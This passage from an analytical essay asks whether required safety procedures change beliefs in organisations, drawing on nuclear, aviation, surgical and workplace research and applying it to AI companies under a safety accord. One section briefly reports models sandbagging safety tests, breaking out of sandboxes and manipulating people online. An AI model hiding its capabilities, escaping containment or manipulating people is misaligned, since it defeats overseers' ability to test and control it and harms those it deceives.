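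The accord applies to all of a signatory's frontier work, so a comparison group would be harder to find. Microsoft's staff could serve as a rough one, because the company has a safety framework and its chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. However, a company that declined to sign may differ in other ways. A better test would be for one company to introduce its new checks team by team in a random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did with the surgical checklist. Four or five months would be enough for this, but a company that considers the checks urgent might reasonably refuse to make some teams wait.

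An outside auditor could run the survey. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors interview staff, see governance records and other confidential information, and periodically examine a company's safety culture in depth. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry, much as Millstone's overseer agreed not to take other work from the plant's owner. They also warn that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and could gain from more auditing, but the audits they propose would produce evidence that the companies have not produced.

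Employees surveyed at Millstone knew that their jobs depended on favourable answers. An auditor's survey would have the same weakness, because staff at a company whose value depends on its next model have a similar incentive. Publishing only industry-wide results would reduce this incentive, but then nobody could tell which company had improved.

### How far AI companies resemble plants and airlines

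Robinson argues that AI companies do not know how to achieve the necessary care, "but other people do". People who run nuclear plants and airlines know how to build in backups, but their experience may not show how required procedures would affect beliefs at an AI company.

Safety work also moves faster at AI companies. Robinson oversaw 12 launch reports in 42 months, an average of one every three and a half months. The FAA gave aircraft manufacturers about three years to set up safety management systems, while the accord gave AI companies about three months to hire an auditor. At the hospital in Bergen, staff had used the checklist for up to a year before the second survey, and their views of safety had hardly changed. A new kind of model may make a check obsolete before an AI engineer has practised it for that long. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about an AI system can become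 misleading within days or weeks, although they expect governance and safety culture to change more slowly. An engineer might therefore develop a lasting habit of checking carefully even if the checks kept changing.

Competition adds to the time pressure. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. A reactor's safety limits don't depend on what other plants do, but an AI company that measures risk this way could relax its own standard because a rival had already done so.

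AI companies have also had fewer accidents to learn from. Airlines adopted teamwork training after crashes, and nuclear regulators created new safety groups after Three Mile Island. Stelling and colleagues argue that AI companies can't rely on learning from accidents, because some harms could be global or irreversible. That argument still holds for the worst cases, but the companies now have plenty of warnings to study. Benton mentions the Hugging Face attack, which involved hundreds of agents, and cases in which Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. Benton thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck.

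AI staff have a harder time seeing that a check has worked. A surgical team that notices an antibiotic was not given can give it, and knows at once that the pause was useful. A model that passes a safety test may be safe, or it may have hidden what it can do, which is known as sandbagging. Robinson raises the related problem that some models are now good at breaking out of the sandboxes built to contain them. Inspectors checking a reactor lid for corrosion do not have to worry that the lid is deceiving them. If AI staff suspect that a model can fool a test, repeating the test every week could make them less confident in it, perhaps rightly.

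There is also less agreement about the hazard of AI. Everyone at a nuclear plant accepts that a meltdown would be a disaster, even if they disagree about how likely it is. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction is far from universally shared. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismissed the concerns of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "distraction", and then signed the same accord as Amodei. According to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, President Trump called warnings about AI "hoaxes" on 14 September. He presented the accord about two weeks later. Kelman found that people are more likely to internalise a message from a source they consider credible. Staff who fear a catastrophe may not look to these signatories to explain why the controls matter, while staff who share Huang's view may see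 the controls as a response to public alarm.

There is probably more agreement inside the safety teams. Benton says that fears of extinction are not fringe views at these companies, and notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all called reducing that risk a global priority. But agreeing that a disaster is possible does not determine what staff should do day to day. A reactor operator can compare a temperature with a written limit, whereas all twelve AI companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, so two engineers could both believe in such a rule and still disagree about whether it requires them to stop.

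## How prior commitment to safety changes the order

A safety law applies equally to companies whose staff fear a catastrophe and companies whose staff think the fear is exaggerated. There are two opposite predictions about which companies will change more.

One prediction is that requirements help most where commitment is low, because there is more to gain. Suppose surgical teams at a careful hospital already check before 90% of operations that the patient has had antibiotics, while teams at a careless hospital check before 50%. A requirement that raised both to 100% would change one operation in ten at the careful hospital and one in two at the careless one. The rival prediction is that staff follow a procedure in earnest only where they already care about safety. The careless hospital would then report 100% while its teams carried on much as before.

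Both predictions could be right, because requiring the check could change conduct most at the careless hospital without convincing anyone there. The careless hospital is also the better place to look for changes in belief that follow changes in behaviour, because fewer of its staff already believe in the check.

In *Motivations, Attitudes, Perceptions and Skills*, a report for the government agency Safe Work Australia, Braithwaite (2011) raises the possibility that a law will fail with both careful and careless organisations. Careful ones may resent a regulator that ignores the measures they have already taken, and feel less responsible for doing more than the law requires, while careless ones may do the minimum.

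### From pathological to generative

Many safety specialists rate organisations using a maturity model, a scale that describes stages of safety culture from worst to best. One of its main sources is the work of the sociologist Ron Westrum, who sorted organisations by how they treat information. Westrum called an organisation pathological if its people hide information and punish whoever brings bad news. A bureaucratic organisation tolerates people who bring bad news but may ignore what they report. A generative organisation looks for bad news and trains people to report it.

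The psychologist Patrick Hudson renamed the bureaucratic stage "calculative" and added a reactive stage before it and a proactive one after it. Parker, Lawrie and Hudson (2006) developed the five-stage version further, using earlier research and interviews. Hudson, in *Safety Culture*, gives detailed descriptions of the stages for oil and gas companies, including how each kind of company handles procedures:

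| Stage | Safety procedures |
|---|---|
| Pathological | The company does the minimum the law requires |
| Reactive | Managers rewrite procedures after an accident to prevent the same one |
| Calculative | The company has a great many procedures but rarely checks whether staff know or use them |
| Proactive | Staff rewrite the procedures |
| Generative | Staff write a small number of procedures, which become part of their training |

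Hudson thinks a regulator can force a company to adopt the procedures of the calculative stage, but that "individual beliefs generally lag behind corporate intentions" at that stage. The company may have an impressive safety record and still treat safety as an extra. Hudson also thinks regulators become an obstacle later, because the most advanced companies want to drop some of the specialist safety staff and elaborate management systems that the law requires.

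This model therefore contains part of each prediction. Outside pressure does the most good at careless companies, but it mainly changes what they do, and conviction needs another source. To build conviction, Hudson adapts a model of how people give up smoking. Staff first become aware of a better way of working, feel a need for it and believe they can achieve it. They then make a plan and act on it.

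So Hudson describes procedures coming before belief as a company develops over the long term, but belief coming before action in each deliberate step forward. Both could be true if managers became convinced early and most of their staff only after years of following the procedures, though Hudson does not say this explicitly.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1998) gives a simpler scale for nuclear organisations. At first, safety rests solely on rules and regulations. Good safety performance then becomes an organisational goal, and finally the organisation believes it can always improve. A regulator can write the rules, but whether a company adopts safety as its own goal depends on the company. That step resembles internalisation in Kelman's sense, applied to an organisation instead of a person.

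### Matching the method to the stage

The psychologists Mark Fleming and Ronny Lardner turned the idea of stages into practical advice. Fleming had developed a five-level model for the British offshore oil industry, with levels called emerging, managing, involving, cooperating and continually improving. *Towards a Mature Safety Culture* (Lardner, Fleming and Joyner, 2001) recommends different actions at each level and advises against skipping a level. A company at the bottom should first get its managers committed, then develop a sense of personal responsibility among frontline staff, and then get everyone cooperating on safety. A company near the top mainly has to fight complacency.

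The advice is plausible. The *Safety Culture ToolKit* from RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, says that at the emerging level most frontline staff aren't interested in safety and use it only to gain leverage in other disputes. If asked to observe and correct each other's work, they would probably fill in many of the forms hastily.

To support their advice, Lardner and colleagues observe that identical programmes have worked at one site and failed at a technically similar one in the same organisation. They attribute this to differences in maturity, but don't name the sites or give any figures, and a better manager or a local pay dispute could also explain the difference. Britain's Health and Safety Executive agrees in *Human factors* that the success of a behavioural safety programme depends largely on the existing culture. But the reading list there includes three reports that Fleming wrote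 or co-wrote, so its opinion may not be independent.

They first applied the method at BP's Dalmeny oil terminal in Scotland in late 2000. About 75 people, three-quarters of the workforce, attended workshops and rated the terminal at about the third of the five levels. Maintenance and marine crews rated it lower than others did. Three months after the project ended, the terminal's manager reported that staff had set up their own system for reporting near misses and were filing about three reports a day. They had also revived safety teams that had been inactive for years.

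This is encouraging, but Lardner and colleagues do not report a second measurement of the terminal's level. The manager co-wrote the paper, and Lardner's firm had trademarked the model and provided the assessment. BP also chose a site that already had a fairly strong safety culture for the workshops. The model is meant only for organisations that already comply with safety law and have an adequate safety management system, so it is little help with the companies that worry regulators most.

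A regulator can also respond to differences in commitment without assigning anyone to a stage. In responsive regulation, which Braithwaite describes, inspectors start by explaining and persuading. If a company does not cooperate, they move to closer audits and fines, and can eventually shut the site. The company's response to the early steps helps show how committed it is.

### Whether organisations climb the stages in order

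Few researchers have tested maturity models. Goncalves Filho and Waterson, in *Maturity Models and Safety Culture*, reviewed 41 publications from 2000 to early 2017. In 33 of them, the main aim was to develop or adapt a model. Eighteen reported no check of whether the model gave consistent results or measured what it was supposed to. They quote the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who wrote in 2006 that "we know little or nothing" about whether companies can move up the maturity scale. Hale called for studies that followed companies over time.

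More recent research still doesn't show whether a new requirement moves an organisation from one stage to the next. In *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health*, Curti, Gallo and colleagues reviewed 17 studies published from 2021 onwards. Twelve developed a new or adapted model, but only two of these tested its validity. None of the 17 used a model to judge whether a workplace intervention had worked.

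Hudson argues for a fixed order mainly on logical grounds. In his account, a proactive company uses systems typical of a calculative one, so it must have gone through the calculative stage. This shows that a proactive company needs those systems, but its staff could have cared about safety before it had them. Some AI companies may be in this position, since their researchers fear a catastrophe but their written procedures are still limited.

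By definition, a generative company has both good procedures and staff who believe in safety, so finding the two together in generative companies doesn't show which came first.

Companies may also move back to earlier stages. Hudson warns that managers often relax after a run of good results. Goncalves Filho and Waterson object that the models suggest steady progress, while employees' beliefs can rise and fall over short periods. Giving a whole company a single level can also hide large differences within it, like those between the crews at Dalmeny. The stages are useful for starting a conversation about safety, but there is little evidence that organisations have to pass through them in order.

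### Deep and surface compliance

Fleming and Lardner (2002) write in *Strategies to promote safe behaviour* that good safety systems do not guarantee success, because success depends on how organisations "live" them. For example, one theatre nurse might count the surgical sponges and speak up if one is missing, while another writes down the expected number without counting, just to fill in the form. An inspector who reads only the forms would conclude that both nurses complied.

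In *More to safety compliance than meets the eye*, Hu, Yeo and Griffin (2020) distinguish deep compliance, which means following a rule in a way that achieves its purpose, from surface compliance, which means doing just enough to appear compliant. They tested the distinction with two rounds of data from workers whose jobs involved following safety rules. Griffin had also worked on the Australian hospital study of safety motivation.

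Workers who thought their managers were committed to safety showed more deep compliance and less surface compliance, as we would expect if staff internalise procedures mainly in committed organisations. Deep compliance was also associated with fewer accidents, injuries and near misses, and surface compliance with more. But surface compliance may not have caused the extra accidents, because a crew that is always short of time might both rush its paperwork and get hurt more often.

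More surprisingly, workers who thought they would be punished for breaking the rules showed more deep compliance but no more surface compliance. This counts against the idea that penalties lead only to box-ticking. It doesn't show that penalties change beliefs, because a nurse might count the sponges carefully out of fear of losing her job. Supervisors who punish violations may also be more likely to explain the rules, which could account for the result.

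### Defiance and disregard among Australian workers

Braithwaite's report for Safe Work Australia looks more directly at what workers think of safety rules and the people who enforce them. In 2009 and 2010, interviewers telephoned 762 workers in construction, manufacturing, agriculture, transport, and health and community services, where injuries are relatively common.

The survey measured two negative attitudes. The first, dismissive defiance, is directed at the safety authorities. It combines disengagement, such as not caring whether one is doing what the inspectors want, with game playing, such as ticking the boxes on safety checklists to "make the paperwork look good but nothing more". The second, disregard for safety, concerns the job itself. In the survey, 27% agreed that work pressure sometimes led them to take shortcuts on safety, and 29% agreed that it was sometimes necessary to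 depart from safety requirements.

Braithwaite compared these attitudes with two outcomes. The first was how consistently people at the workplace followed safe routines, such as wearing protective equipment and reporting near misses. The second, "safety self-management", was whether respondents felt able to deal with hazards and responsible for doing so. The routines are close to safety compliance, while self-management is closer to what makes people participate voluntarily.

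| Correlation with | Safe routines | Safety self-management |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | −0.25 | −0.43 |
| Game playing | −0.18 | −0.35 |
| Disregard for safety | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Formal ways to take part, such as training and elected representatives | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Open discussion of safety at work | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Attitudes had a weaker link with the workplace's routines than with self-management. Game playing accounted for only about 3% of the variation in reported routines, so a workplace can apparently keep up its routines even when some staff are cynical about them. Formal ways to take part had a much stronger link with routines, but in Braithwaite's statistical models they were linked to self-management only indirectly, through lower defiance or lower disregard.

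If these links are causal, a regulator can get people who don't respect it to follow safe routines, but should not count on them to notice an unfamiliar danger. Braithwaite points out that routines help little when a machine breaks down in an unexpected way and somebody has to decide what to do.

The survey also provides a rough test of whether safety structures work only where safety is already good. Braithwaite repeated the analysis for the 13% of the sample, about 100 people, who considered their workplace unsafe, and the results were substantively the same. This is some evidence that safety structures can help in careless workplaces too, but a sample of 100 could easily miss a moderate difference. Braithwaite had also adjusted the models until they fitted the data, and describes them as a source of hypotheses for later studies.

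Each person answered all the questions in one phone call, so the survey can't show what came first. Some questions also overlap. A person who says they take shortcuts is unlikely to say they have taken safety issues on board, so the correlation of −0.48 partly reflects that overlap.

### Selection, ceilings and regression to the mean

Cases from other industries seem to support the view that procedures become established where people are already committed to safety. Nuclear plants that chose to have independent safety engineers reportedly acted on their advice, while plants that only did what the regulator ordered largely ignored that advice. Deaths fell in hospitals that volunteered to test the surgical checklist, but did not change significantly in Ontario, where hospitals had to publish their use of it. Most pilots had better attitudes after compulsory teamwork training, but a minority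 had worse ones.

However, organisations that volunteer usually differ from others in more than commitment, a problem known as selection. The volunteer nuclear plants could have had better results because of their age, and the volunteer hospitals because researchers helped them. Selection explains less about the pilots, since airlines sent both enthusiasts and sceptics. But personality seems to have affected the pilots' results, and an arrogant pilot may still care a great deal about safety.

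A ceiling effect can create the opposite impression, that requirements persuade the uncommitted most, because people who already rate a practice near the top of the scale have little room to raise their score. Pursell and colleagues followed Irish bar workers and found that support for the smoking ban rose by 28 percentage points among smokers and 12 among non-smokers. But 61% of the smokers had not supported the ban beforehand, compared with 31% of the non-smokers. As a share of those initial non-supporters, the net gain was 46% for smokers and 39% for non-smokers, which removes most of the apparent difference.

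Regression to the mean has a similar effect whenever researchers sort people or departments by their first score. A very low score usually reflects some bad luck as well as low commitment, and the bad luck is unlikely to recur. Suppose the average hospital department scores 3.5 out of 5 for commitment to safety, and 70% of the variation between departments is lasting while the rest is chance. If nothing changes, departments that scored 2.5 will score about 2.8 on average the next time, and those that scored 4.5 will score about 4.2.

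Now suppose a compulsory checklist raises every department's commitment by 0.2. The low-scoring department goes from 2.5 to 3.0, and the high-scoring one goes from 4.5 to 4.4. A researcher would probably conclude that the checklist had won over the sceptics and annoyed the enthusiasts, although it had the same effect on both. A comparison with departments that had equally low or high scores but no checklist would reveal the mistake, because their scores would also drift towards the average. The researcher could also survey everyone twice beforehand, using one survey to sort the departments and the other as the baseline.

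Regression to the mean is not the whole explanation, because it should have narrowed the gap between the nuclear plants' safety records after 1981, but the gap was just as wide in 1983.

Selection effects therefore tend to make requirements look more effective among people already committed to safety, while ceiling effects and regression to the mean make them look more effective among the uncommitted. The cases combine these distortions in different ways, so counting how many support each prediction would not show which one is right.

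### Measuring commitment first

A proper test would measure commitment before anyone announced the requirement, separate the more committed organisations from the less committed, and then track beliefs and conduct in each group. None of the studies of pilots, nuclear plants or hospitals did all of this. Pilots gave most of their answers before they returned to flying, and Marcus inferred the nuclear plants' commitment mainly from their response to the order.

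The Norwegian checklist research came closer, but its surveys were anonymous, so researchers could not follow the people who were least committed at the start. It also covered only five surgical specialties, too few to compare committed specialties with uncommitted ones.

A health ministry could run a larger version when it next makes a procedure compulsory. Before the announcement, it could survey staff at a hundred hospitals about their commitment to safety, then randomly assign start dates within the high-scoring and low-scoring groups of hospitals. Observers could check how thoroughly staff carried out the procedure, and the ministry could use confidential surveys to track what the same staff thought of it. Suppose staff at low-scoring hospitals first carried out the procedure properly and then came to value it, while staff at similar hospitals still waiting to start did not come to value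 it. That would be good evidence that changing behaviour first can change beliefs without much prior commitment.
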